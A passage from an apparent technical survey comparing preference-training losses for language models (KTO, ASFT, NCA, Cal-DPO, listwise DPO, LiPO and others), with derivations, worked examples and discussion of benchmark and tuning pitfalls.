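The bracket is the probability that exactly one of two independent events occurs, so it is at most one and its logarithm is at most zero. ASFT's loss is therefore an upper bound on ORPO's. For the worked pair, ASFT's loss is 1.681, and adding the extra term of −1.156 gives ORPO's loss of 0.524.

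The bound does not depend on odds. For any scores s_w and s_l,

log(1 + e^(s_l − s_w)) ≤ log(1 + e^(−s_w)) + log(1 + e^(s_l)),

because multiplying out the right-hand side only adds positive terms inside the logarithm. DPO's loss has a pointwise upper bound of the same kind.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that minimising ASFT's loss automatically minimises ORPO's. This holds at the common minimum, where p(y_w) is one and p(y_l) is zero, but before that point, lowering ASFT's preference term can raise ORPO's. If p(y_w) rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while p(y_l) rises from 0.1 to 0.2, ASFT's term falls from 1.71 to 1.43 and ORPO's rises from 0.37 to 0.46.

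They also point out that both preference terms already contain −log p(y_w), so the separate fine-tuning term may be redundant. For ASFT this is plainly right, since the full loss is

−(1 + λ) log p(y_w) − λ log(1 − p(y_l)),

and the fine-tuning term only changes the weights. For ORPO the argument is weaker, because the extra logarithm largely cancels −log p(y_w) when both probabilities are small. If both average log-probabilities in the worked pair fall by 1, ASFT's preference term rises from 1.68 to 2.56, but ORPO's only from 0.524 to 0.545. ORPO's preference term therefore gives little of the protection that a real fine-tuning term would.

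Neither ORPO nor ASFT originally had a β like DPO's. The ASFT paper uses the letter for the weight of the preference term, which is λ here. Gorbatovski and colleagues multiply the log-odds by a β inside the sigmoid, giving −log σ(β[o(y_w) − o(y_l)]) for ORPO and −log σ(βo(y_w)) − log σ(−βo(y_l)) for ASFT. Setting β to 1 recovers the original losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues got better results from both methods by tuning this β and moving fine-tuning into a separate earlier stage. As in DPO, the new β controls how soon the gradient fades as the scores improve, but it cannot keep the policy close to a reference model because the score does not include one.

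Wang and colleagues argue that ASFT balances raising the preferred response and lowering the rejected one, whereas losses based on Bradley–Terry lower the rejected response faster than they raise the preferred one. Their argument uses derivatives with respect to probabilities. With respect to log p, a pairwise logistic loss on log-probabilities has gradients of equal size for the two responses. The gradient of ASFT's preference term has size 1 for the preferred response and p(y_l)/(1 − p(y_l)) for the rejected one, which is 0.198 in the worked pair. ASFT is therefore closer to fine-tuning with a mild penalty on rejected responses. This penalty needs averaging over tokens, because it would practically vanish if computed from the rejected response's full probability of e^(−18).

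### KTO

ASFT is a pointwise loss, meaning that it has the form ψ₊(s(y_w)) + ψ₋(s(y_l)). Each term depends on only one response, so the two responses need not answer the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to train on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, such as answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

They start from prospect theory, in which Kahneman and Tversky described how people value uncertain amounts of money. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, respond less and less to each further unit, and typically weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO replaces money with the log-ratio a(y) = log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)], and the original value function with a sigmoid, which is easier to optimise. The loss for one response is

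- λ_D[1 − σ(β(a(y) − z₀))] if it is desirable,
- λ_U[1 − σ(β(z₀ − a(y)))] if it is undesirable.

The reference point z₀ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which equals the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. A desirable response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds z₀. In the worked pair, the better response has a log-ratio a(y_w) of 2. If z₀ is 3, that response falls below the reference point even though training has made it more likely.

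KTO estimates z₀ without sampling from the policy, which would be slow. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. The estimate is biased. Because every example in the batch shares it, it also does not measure how good the responses to a particular prompt usually are.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that z₀ makes the model learn exactly what makes a response desirable, because crudely increasing a response's probability also raises the KL divergence, so the model makes no progress. But they do not pass gradients through z₀, so it changes only the weight of each example, which is largest when a(y) equals z₀ and falls as a(y) moves away from z₀ in either direction. Including z₀ still seems to help. In their tests on Mistral-7B, removing it lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K and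 from 52.6% to 49.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

KTO's weight fades on both sides of its reference point, so it gives little weight to a desirable response that the policy has made very unlikely. DPO, by contrast, gives a badly misranked pair nearly full weight. Down-weighting such examples is useful if the label is wrong and harmful if the example is correct but hard.

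The sigmoid also makes KTO insensitive to the size of a majority. Suppose a share q of people call a response desirable, both λ are 1, and u = β(a(y) − z₀). The expected loss is then q − (2q − 1)σ(u). If q exceeds one half, this loss keeps falling as u grows, so with z₀ fixed it pushes a(y) toward infinity whether 51% of people like the response or everybody does. Replacing 1 − σ with −log σ would give u a finite target, the log-odds of q, but in the same tests this change cut accuracy on GSM8K to 42.5%.

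The weights λ_D and λ_U are meant to model loss aversion, but both are 1 by default. When one label is more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ_D n_D is 1 to 1.5 times λ_U n_U, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. This weights gains at least as heavily as losses, contrary to the loss aversion described in prospect theory. They suggest weighting losses more heavily when avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic text.

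### APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO

The other three losses use preference pairs and the log-ratio a(y), but each constrains the values of the two scores as well as the difference between them.

APO-Zero, from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), minimises

−σ(βa(y_w)) + σ(βa(y_l)).

Apart from a constant, APO-Zero is KTO on a pair with z₀ fixed at zero and both λ at 1. Using it assumes that every preferred response deserves more probability than the reference gives it and every rejected one less, which is doubtful when the model already writes better responses than those in the data. A related loss, APO-down, is designed to produce low scores instead. In the paper's experiments, DPO's scores first followed those of APO-Zero and later those of APO-down.

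NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) gets its zero point from a guessing game. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, imagine drawing a response from either the reference or the optimal policy π*, with equal chances, and guessing which one produced it. The probability that it was π* is

π*(y)/[π*(y) + π_ref(y)] = σ(log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)]).

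The log-ratio itself thus has a meaning, and zero means that both sources are equally likely. Training a classifier for this game on preference pairs gives the loss

−log σ(βa(y_w)) − ½ log σ(−βa(y_w)) − ½ log σ(−βa(y_l)).

The better response appears in two opposing terms of the loss, which balance at βa(y_w) = log 2. At β = 1, the target is therefore twice its reference probability. The optimal policy would also double that probability if these were the only two possible responses, the reference gave each a probability of one half, and the better one should get all the probability. At β = 0.1, the target is about 1,000 times (2^10) the reference probability. The worse response has no such target, and its score can fall without limit.

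With explicit rewards r(y) and a temperature α, the ideal NCA score is r(y)/α − log E_{y∼π_ref}[exp(r(y)/α)]. The second term sets the baseline, and the best response always scores at least zero. The NCA paper leaves this term as an arbitrary function of the prompt for DPO. If the data covered every response, the requirement that probabilities sum to one would determine the term for DPO too, but a pair of responses is not enough to determine it. The NCA derivation also requires the exponentials of the scores to average to one under the reference policy. This holds automatically at β = 1, but for β below 1 only the reference policy itself satisfies it, so the theory only approximately describes NCA at the small values of β commonly used.

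Cal-DPO sets numerical targets. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give every preferred response a reward of ½ and every rejected one −½, and add two squared errors to a logistic loss without β:

−log σ(a(y_w) − a(y_l)) + (a(y_w) − 1/(2β))² + (a(y_l) + 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1 the targets are 5 and −5, so the better response should become about 150 times as likely as under the reference and the worse one about 1/150 as likely. These targets cannot hold for all responses at once. If responses with a target of 5 made up half of the reference's probability, their new probabilities would add up to about 74 instead of 1. The few responses in a dataset normally have so little probability that this causes no problem.

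The squared errors can also be written as

½(ρ − 1/β)² + ½(a(y_w) + a(y_l))².

The left part is IPO's loss with a different target and weight, and only the right part depends on the absolute level of the scores. In the worked pair, the left part is 24.5 and the right part is 0.5, so Cal-DPO is mostly a pairwise loss with a pointwise correction.

### Raising or lowering both scores together

Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the structural difference by adding a small amount ε to the score of every response to one prompt. Under a pairwise loss f(s(y_w) − s(y_l)), the derivatives with respect to the two scores are f′ and −f′, which sum to zero. Under a pointwise loss the sum is

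ψ₊′(s(y_w)) + ψ₋′(s(y_l)),

which is zero only by coincidence. For ASFT's preference term it is p(y_w) + p(y_l) − 1, or −0.61 in the worked pair, so training favors raising both scores.

The shift is an idealisation, because the probabilities of all responses cannot rise together. The probabilities of the two responses in a preference pair can rise or fall together, and under DPO they often both fall. The next table gives the loss on the worked pair at β = 0.1, before and after both log-probabilities fall by 5.

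| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| KTO, with z₀ = 0 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| APO-Zero | −0.075 | −0.071 |
| NCA | 1.319 | 1.350 |
| Cal-DPO | 25.05 | 65.05 |

All four pointwise losses penalise the fall, but only Cal-DPO does so strongly. A sigmoid is almost linear near zero, so when βa(y) is small, APO-Zero and KTO depend almost entirely on the difference between the scores. At β = 1, the same fall would raise the APO-Zero loss from −0.61 to −0.04, undoing most of the improvement from training.

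At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero. If z₀ is also zero and the two λ are equal, all four losses give the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities weights of equal size and opposite sign. Their first step on a pair therefore has the same direction as DPO's, and it lowers the probability of the better response under the same condition on the gradients. The losses can correct this drop only after the scores have changed.

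### Choosing between pairwise and pointwise losses

Preference pairs don't record how good either response is in absolute terms. A judge who picks the better of two excellent answers leaves the same record as one who picks the better of two terrible ones. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt leaves Bradley–Terry preferences unchanged, but Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it changes KTO's values if the reference point stays fixed. A pointwise loss applied to preference pairs therefore needs an assumption about absolute quality, usually that the winner is good and the loser bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their own version of this assumption naive. When both responses refuse an unsafe request, it trains the model against a refusal that the developer wants.

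Labels on single responses can contain that missing information, since a user can reject every answer to a prompt. KTO is the natural choice for such data, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable responses before training Llama-7B, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones, and KTO still beat DPO trained on all the pairs. They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, and kept only one response per prompt for KTO, which cut the training data by 72%. KTO won 63% of comparisons with the SFT target responses and DPO won 60%, with margins of error of nearly four points each, so the two methods performed about equally.

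When the data come in pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO if the labels have little noise and few preference cycles, and KTO otherwise. They argue partly that DPO's optimal policy can favor the response a minority prefers, if the reference favors it strongly enough, while a KTO update always makes the majority's choice relatively more likely. But this compares DPO's optimum with a single KTO step, and a single DPO step from the reference also moves towards the majority. A better reason to expect KTO to tolerate noise is that it gives less and less weight to examples as the policy fits them very badly.

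For clean pairs, a pairwise loss avoids an assumption that the data cannot support. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise losses also waste some of a model's capacity adjusting the level of each prompt's scores. If a developer has ratings for each response, NCA can use them directly by weighting each response by its share of the exponentiated rewards. Converting the ratings into pairs would discard information about how good each response was.

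## Listwise losses

Preference data often start as a list of responses to one prompt, ranked by a labeller or scored by a reward model. The developer then splits the list into pairs to suit a loss such as DPO's. A listwise loss uses all the scores in the list together, without splitting it into pairs.

### What cutting a list into pairs loses

Ouyang and colleagues turned each ranking into every pair it implies. Meng and colleagues kept only the best and worst of five responses, which discards the middle three and can distort the comparison between the other two. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and judges' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model described below. If judges compare only the first and third responses, the odds that the first wins are e² to 1, or about 7.4. Among full rankings with one of these two at the top and the other at the bottom, the odds that the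 first is at the top are e³ to 1, or about 20. A Bradley–Terry loss trained on such pairs would therefore exaggerate the difference in reward. The exaggeration comes from noise in the judgements, so it matters less when a reward model with fixed scores does the ranking.

Using every pair avoids this distortion but treats the pairs as independent evidence, even though a ranking that puts A above B and B above C already implies that A beats C. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares fitting all pairs with fitting whole rankings when rewards are linear in known features. Both methods recover the true rewards as data accumulate, but fitting whole rankings gives a smaller variance. The difference is small if judges follow the Plackett–Luce model. For equally good responses, each with its own reward parameter,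 the paper's variance formulas imply that the all-pairs method needs about 4% more rankings to reach the same precision when lists have three responses and 13% more when they have eight. The increase never exceeds a third.

Proving that longer rankings help at all was harder. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) point out that earlier performance guarantees did not improve with longer feedback and sometimes got worse. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can improve sample efficiency, but found that splitting the same rankings into pairs ran faster and performed better in practice.

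### The Plackett–Luce version of DPO

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response in the list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, a response's chance of being picked is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = Π_{k=1}^{K−1} exp r(y_k) / [exp r(y_k) + … + exp r(y_K)].

To turn this into a loss for the policy, write u_k for the scaled score β log[π_θ(y_k)/π_ref(y_k)] and replace each reward with u_k + β log Z(x), as in DPO's derivation. Every exponential then contains the factor Z(x)^β. That factor appears in the numerator and in each term of the denominator, so it cancels at every stage. The negative logarithm of what remains is the listwise DPO loss:

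L = −E[Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} log(e^{u_k} / Σ_{j=k}^{K} e^{u_j})].

With two responses there is only one stage, and its probability is e^{u₁}/(e^{u₁} + e^{u₂}) = σ(u₁ − u₂), so the loss reduces to ordinary DPO. Rafailov and colleagues sketched the listwise version in an appendix to the DPO paper, as *Follow the Winners* (2026) notes, but did not test it.

For example, three responses might have scaled scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.1, listed from most to least preferred. The model gives the first response a 39.1% chance of being picked from all three, and the second a 52.5% chance of being picked from the remaining two. The ranking therefore has a probability of about 0.205, and the loss is 1.584. The three pairwise logistic losses are 0.598, 0.554 and 0.644, which add up to 1.797.

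The pairwise sum is never smaller than the listwise loss. At stage k, the listwise loss is log(1 + Σ_{j>k} e^{u_j − u_k}), while the pairwise losses add up to log Π_{j>k} (1 + e^{u_j − u_k}). As with ASFT's bound on ORPO, expanding the product gives the expression inside the listwise logarithm, and any extra terms are positive. The two losses differ even when all scores are zero (1.792 for listwise and 2.079 for pairwise), so the difference in size alone is little evidence of which loss trains better.

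When training starts from the reference, the all-pairs loss pushes the best response up as hard as it pushes the worst one down. The Plackett–Luce loss pushes the worst response down harder, because it lowers that response's score at every stage but raises the best one's only at the first. In a list of eight, the upward push on the best response's score is 0.875 and the downward push on the worst one's is 1.72. Listwise DPO therefore puts more weight on suppressing bad responses, which may be a drawback because this can easily lower good ones too. Like DPO's loss, the listwise loss stays the same when the probabilities of all the responses in the list fall by the same proportion.

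In 2024, Song and colleagues used the Plackett–Luce likelihood to train language models with Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which treats the policy itself as the ranker. Lambert mentions that the likelihood was also used in reward modelling for the early Starling chat models, and *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses it in listwise DPO on ranked video captions.

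### What a Plackett–Luce loss assumes

The model assumes independence from irrelevant alternatives: the odds of picking one response over another do not depend on what else is in the list. Near-copies break this assumption. Suppose judges split evenly between responses A and B, and the developer adds a close paraphrase of B. With equal rewards, the model predicts that A will come first in a third of rankings, but judges who care about content will still put A first about half the time. Raising A's reward by log 2 would correct that prediction, but the model would then predict that A beats B two times in three. Lists sampled from a single language model can easily contain such paraphrases.

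Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, describe an equivalent formulation in which the judge adds independent random noise to each reward and sorts the results. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses this independence to speed up learning in theory. An algorithm can fill a list with copies of two items and extract many independent comparisons from a single ranking. The paper notes that this benefit may be an artefact of the model, since no human would rank identical copies independently.

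A Plackett–Luce loss also treats every position in a ranking as correct, even when two responses are practically tied. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) relaxes this assumption by allowing for uncertainty about each list's ranking.

### LiPO and learning to rank

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies learning to rank, the methods search engines use to order documents for a query, to language models. The prompt corresponds to the query, the responses to the documents, and the scaled log-ratio u_k to the relevance score. Each response also has a label ψ_k between 0 and 1 that measures its quality.

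This puts pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses in one framework. The table gives each loss for a single list and its results on two tasks, Reddit summaries and HH dialogues. Each result is the percentage of comparisons, judged by Google's PaLM 2, that the trained model won against the fine-tuning target text. The 95% margins of error are 0.9 to 1.3 points.

| Loss | Formula for one list | Summaries | Dialogues |
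|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared | Σ_k (ψ_k − u_k)² | 39.9 | 22.0 |
| Pointwise sigmoid | −Σ_k [ψ_k log σ(u_k) + (1 − ψ_k) log σ(−u_k)] | 49.3 | 25.7 |
| Softmax | −Σ_k (ψ_k/Σ_j ψ_j) log(e^{u_k}/Σ_j e^{u_j}) | 58.6 | 28.9 |
| Pairwise hinge | Σ_{ψ_i>ψ_j} max(0, 1 − u_i + u_j) | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | −Σ_{ψ_i>ψ_j} log σ(u_i − u_j) | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | −Σ_k log(e^{u_k}/Σ_{j≥k} e^{u_j}) | 67.1 | 43.3 |
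| LiPO-λ | −Σ_{ψ_i>ψ_j} Δ_ij log σ(u_i − u_j) | 68.3 | 47.9 |

LiPO-λ, which Liu and colleagues recommend, is DPO on all pairs with a weight Δ_ij on each:

Δ_ij = |2^{ψ_i} − 2^{ψ_j}| × |1/log(1 + τ(i)) − 1/log(1 + τ(j))|.

Here τ(i) is the rank of response i under the policy's current scores. The first factor is large when the two labels differ a lot, and the second is large when one response is near the top of the policy's ranking and the other is much lower. Their product is the amount by which swapping the two responses would change DCG (discounted cumulative gain), a standard measure of search quality that gives most credit for putting good items first.

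If three responses have labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the policy already ranks them correctly, the weight is 0.71 for the best and worst, 0.30 for the best and middle, and 0.08 for the middle and worst. If the policy ranks them in reverse, the weight for the middle and worst rises to 0.22, because the worst response is now ranked first. If the responses are in the correct order but the labels are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the weight for the best and worst falls from 0.71 to 0.014. Plackett–Luce and unweighted DPO treat the two sets of labels identically.

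The weights, like the choice of f in a pairwise loss, change only how strongly each pair affects the parameter update. They also set no limit on how far apart the scores should move.

### The LiPO experiments

Liu and colleagues started from supervised fine-tuned T5 models with 770 million parameters and sampled eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter model compared every pair of responses, and each response's label was its average predicted chance of winning. The pairwise losses were trained on all the pairs in each list. Every loss in the table used the same lists and labels, with β = 0.05, so the experiment isolates the effect of the loss from that of the data.

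In this comparison, the Plackett–Luce loss did no better than DPO trained on all pairs. LiPO-λ led DPO by 1.2 points on summaries, which is about the margin of error, and by 3.1 points on dialogues. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, it led by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 points on dialogues.

Human raters saw a larger difference between the smaller models. They picked the LiPO-λ summary as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett–Luce, and had no preference in the remaining cases. With the larger policy, the figures were 27%, 25% and 19%, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO fell from 21 percentage points to 2.

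The poor results of the two pointwise losses are weaker evidence against pointwise training in general. The squared loss pulls each scaled score towards a label that is always positive, so it raises the probability of even the worst response. Liu and colleagues also gave PRO the log-ratio score, which makes it identical to listwise DPO. Their PRO result therefore tests the Plackett–Luce formula with that score, not PRO's full training method.

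A further test used human rankings from the OpenAssistant dataset, without a reward model, and had three responses per prompt. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons, DPO 25.5% and Plackett–Luce 23.5%. The test set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO is two or three prompts.

### Losses that use the size of a label

Softmax losses use labels as targets rather than as weights. The best known comes from ListNet, a 2007 ranking method, which matches two distributions over the list of responses. The first gives the probability that each response ranks first under the Plackett–Luce model, e^{u_k}/Σ_j e^{u_j}, and the second is computed from the labels. The loss is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so every gap between scores has a finite target, as in IPO.

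The target depends heavily on how the developer turns labels into a distribution. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes two common choices. The first divides each label by the sum of the labels, which makes the target gap between two responses' scaled scores the logarithm of the ratio of their labels. For labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, the target gap is 0.68 between the first two responses and 3.9 between the last two. The second applies a softmax to the labels, which makes the target gap the difference between the two labels, or 0.49 in both cases. With two responses labelled 1 and 0, dividing by the sum gives DPO, whereas the softmax gives a target gap of 1.

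Liu and colleagues say the softmax loss has a weak result in their table because it suits sparse labels, such as clicks on one search result, rather than lists of plausible responses. The way they formed the target distribution probably also contributed. A response that beats all seven others has a label of about 0.94, and the eight labels add up to 4, so its target share is only 23%, compared with 12.5% at the start of training. Exponentiated rewards with a low temperature would give a sharper target.

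Papers on listwise losses use "LiPO" and λ to mean different things. Ren and colleagues use "LiPO" for the softmax loss with log-ratio scores, which is a different loss from LiPO-λ. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) also uses a softmax loss, but its λ sets the balance between goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

Pairwise losses can use graded labels too. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two methods for when judges say how strongly they prefer a response. One adds a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. The other uses a soft label, such as 0.9 instead of 1. Unlike a margin, a soft label gives the scaled gap a finite target, which is log 9, or about 2.2, for a label of 0.9.

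All these losses assume that differences between labels reflect strength of preference. The LiPO experiments use average win rates as labels, which depend on the other responses in the list, just as IPO's win rate depends on the behaviour policy. If only ranks are available, as in OpenAssistant, the labels are evenly spaced and contain no information about strength, so LiPO-λ's gain factor reflects only the order.

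Like pairwise losses, listwise losses differ in how they score a response. The losses in the LiPO table use the log-ratio, while RRHF, which also starts from ranked lists, uses the model's own log-probability averaged over tokens.

### Newer models and other ranking losses

LiPO's models are now old, and its lead over DPO was mostly small. Tang and Feng repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a much stronger reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They cut off the Plackett–Luce loss after the first two stages, so it uses only the top two places and treats the other three responses as unordered.

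They also tried another choice model, Mallows-RMJ, in which only the order of the responses matters. Each place further down the true ranking multiplies a response's chance of being picked by the same factor, regardless of the differences in quality. After smoothing, its loss for a pair is proportional to σ(u_l − u_w), where u_w and u_l are the scaled scores of the winner and the loser. This loss is bounded above, so badly misranked pairs have little weight, as with the Savage loss.

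The table gives win rates in percent, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 appears with and without its correction for length.

| Loss | Judgements used | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | best and worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 1.5 |
| DPO | pairs implied by top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| Plackett–Luce | top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 3.5 |
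| Mallows-RMJ | best and worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 1.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ | top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 3.5 |

Plackett–Luce had a raw win rate 7.5 points higher than DPO on the best and worst responses, but its win rate was one point lower after correcting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of its advantage. The lead on Arena-Hard also depended on the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, DPO scored 25.9%, Plackett–Luce 24.9% and Mallows-RMJ on the top two 25.8%, and these differences are within the margin of error.

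Overtraining could explain why pairwise training, in the second row, does far worse than Plackett–Luce with the same judgements. The top two places in a list of five imply seven pairs, and Tang and Feng trained on these as separate examples, so the policy saw each prompt seven times as often as in ordinary DPO. Training also took longer because seven separate pairs contain 14 responses to process instead of five. Liu and colleagues computed all the pairwise losses in a list together and found no such penalty.

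Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, propose a family of losses called f-RPO. They treat preference training as estimating how far apart two distributions are, one that favors high-ranked responses and one that favors low-ranked ones. Each measure of distance gives a different loss. For total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, the loss on one list is

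−½ Σ_k c_k σ(u_k),

with weights c_k that depend only on rank. Under their default settings, the weights for five responses are 0.40, 0.26, 0.07, −0.19 and −0.54. With two responses they are 1 and −1, which gives half of APO-Zero's loss.

Although this loss is pointwise, it performed well. Haldar and colleagues trained base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on rankings of five responses. They then had GPT-4.1-mini compare each trained model's answers with those of the base model it started from.

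| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2 | 55.3 | 65.8 | 94.8 |
| Mallows-RMJ | 58.8 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 |
| Plackett–Luce | 56.5 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |

Plackett–Luce came last on all four models, and on Llama 8B it did no better than the untrained model. Together with the LiPO results, this suggests that the usual listwise extension of DPO is a weak choice even when full rankings are available. However, the table doesn't include pairwise DPO, and the win rates aren't corrected for length.

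### Better losses or more labelled responses

Most of these experiments compare losses on the same lists, so they don't measure the effect of longer lists. Liu and colleagues varied list length on Reddit summaries. Most losses, including DPO on all pairs, did better with more than two responses per prompt, but only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily up to eight. A pairwise loss can therefore get much of the benefit of listwise data. But eight responses give up to 28 comparisons per prompt instead of one, so the gain comes partly from having more labels.

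In Tang and Feng's results, more of the gain came from the loss function than from the list. Replacing DPO's loss with Mallows-RMJ on the same best–worst pairs raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 8.5 points, and moving from these pairs to the top two of five added another 4.3. Longer rankings did not help further. With Mallows-RMJ, the corrected win rate was 39.2% when training on only the top place, 42.0% for the top two, 41.1% for the top three and 39.9% for the full order. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to rank reliably and so add noise.

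Haldar and colleagues compared Plackett–Luce with pairwise DPO for the same number of training steps. They measured the rank correlation between the order of a model's length-averaged log-probabilities and the target order, where 1 means perfect agreement. On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation was 0.03 before training, 0.100 after DPO and 0.113 after Plackett–Luce. The differences on two other models were similarly small. If the batches also had the same number of examples, the listwise model was trained on far more labels, because a ranking of five responses contains ten comparisons. A model can also get better at ranking fixed responses without writing better ones, as the win rates for Plackett–Luce show.

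For someone paying for labels, the natural test would compare eight responses to one prompt with two responses to each of four prompts. The nearest evidence is Tang and Feng's training curves, in which Mallows-RMJ on the top two matched DPO's final performance after training on roughly 40% of the prompts. With five responses per prompt, it had by then processed about as many responses as DPO did in its whole run with two per prompt. However, DPO's pairs were the best and worst of five ranked responses, so its full run needed two and a half times as many labelled responses as Mallows-RMJ had used by that point. The two runs also used different loss functions, so it is unclear how much of that saving came from the lists.

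## Comparisons on instruction following and summarisation

A paper that proposes a preference loss usually has a table in which the new loss beats DPO and several others. Such tables are weak evidence about the older losses, because researchers rarely tune rival methods as carefully as their own, and a badly tuned method can look useless even if its loss is sound. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how much tuning matters for DPO alone. They trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of learning rate and β and rated the results on the Elo scale. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination was about 295 points above the worst, which means it would win about 85% of head-to-head comparisons between them. DPO's whole gain over the SFT model was smaller, at 176 points, and the worst combinations scored below the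 SFT model.

Comparing preference losses at the same settings can be unfair, because the best settings can differ between losses. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), which proposes a way of filtering preference data, used one learning rate for DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss separately on Llama 3.1 8B, the best learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for DPO and half that for ORPO. Other papers reuse published baseline results, along with any unequal tuning behind them. Li and Xu compared their loss directly with SimPO but only "indirectly" with other methods, through the results in the SimPO paper.

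Low validation loss does not reliably indicate good settings. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the DPO settings with the lowest validation loss, the chat score was on average 62% of the way from the best score across settings to the worst. Researchers therefore tend to choose settings by benchmark score.

Results also depend on the training data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept the DPO training procedure fixed and varied the dataset, and a small mixture selected with reward scores beat larger datasets. But papers that use the same dataset can rank the losses differently. The SimPO paper, which trained on UltraFeedback, ranks SimPO above DPO and DPO above IPO on AlpacaEval 2. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) used the same dataset, and in one of its two sets of results DPO beat both SimPO and IPO on AlpacaEval 2, while the three were about level on Arena-Hard.

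### What win-rate benchmarks measure

According to Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo, the usual judge on AlpacaEval 2, agrees with human judgements 68.5% of the time, and Llama-3-70B 67.5%. OpenAI's contractors agree with each other only slightly more often, at 72.6%, but a judge model's errors can all be biased in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier test of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates had a 0.96 correlation with the number of distinct tokens in the answers. AlpacaEval 2 introduced its length correction in response to this kind of bias.

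The main argument for AlpacaEval 2 is that its rankings match those of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between answers. Li and Xu give a rank correlation of 0.98. But Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* warns that crowdsourced votes tend to favor sycophancy and flowery language over usefulness, and a benchmark that matches the votes so closely probably has the same bias.

Changing the judge sometimes makes little difference. Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models rank the same nine DPO settings. The correlation between the two judges' rankings was 0.90 to 0.98 for policies with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but −0.27 for a policy with 0.6 billion, perhaps because its answers were too similar in quality to rank.

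Comparisons between losses can be more fragile. OpenAI has retired the model that judged Arena-Hard for the SimPO paper, so *LSC-DPO* (2026) retested that paper's released Llama-3-8B base models with GPT-4.1 as judge. The SFT model scored 26.4%, and every preference-trained model scored lower, including CPO (22.4%), SimPO (20.1%), DPO (16.3%) and IPO (13.4%). On a newer set of Arena-Hard prompts, the SFT model scored 9.2%, DPO 2.3% and SimPO 1.8%. Preference training had improved these models on AlpacaEval 2. The judge may not be the only cause of the reversal, because a similar SFT model scored 2.6% on Arena-Hard in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, and this tenfold gap suggests that something else in the evaluation also differed.

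### Eight losses after a common SFT stage

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to remove most of these inequalities. They compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). For chat, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat, then trained each with every loss on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They tried at least six values of β for each loss and, in most cases, three or four learning rates.

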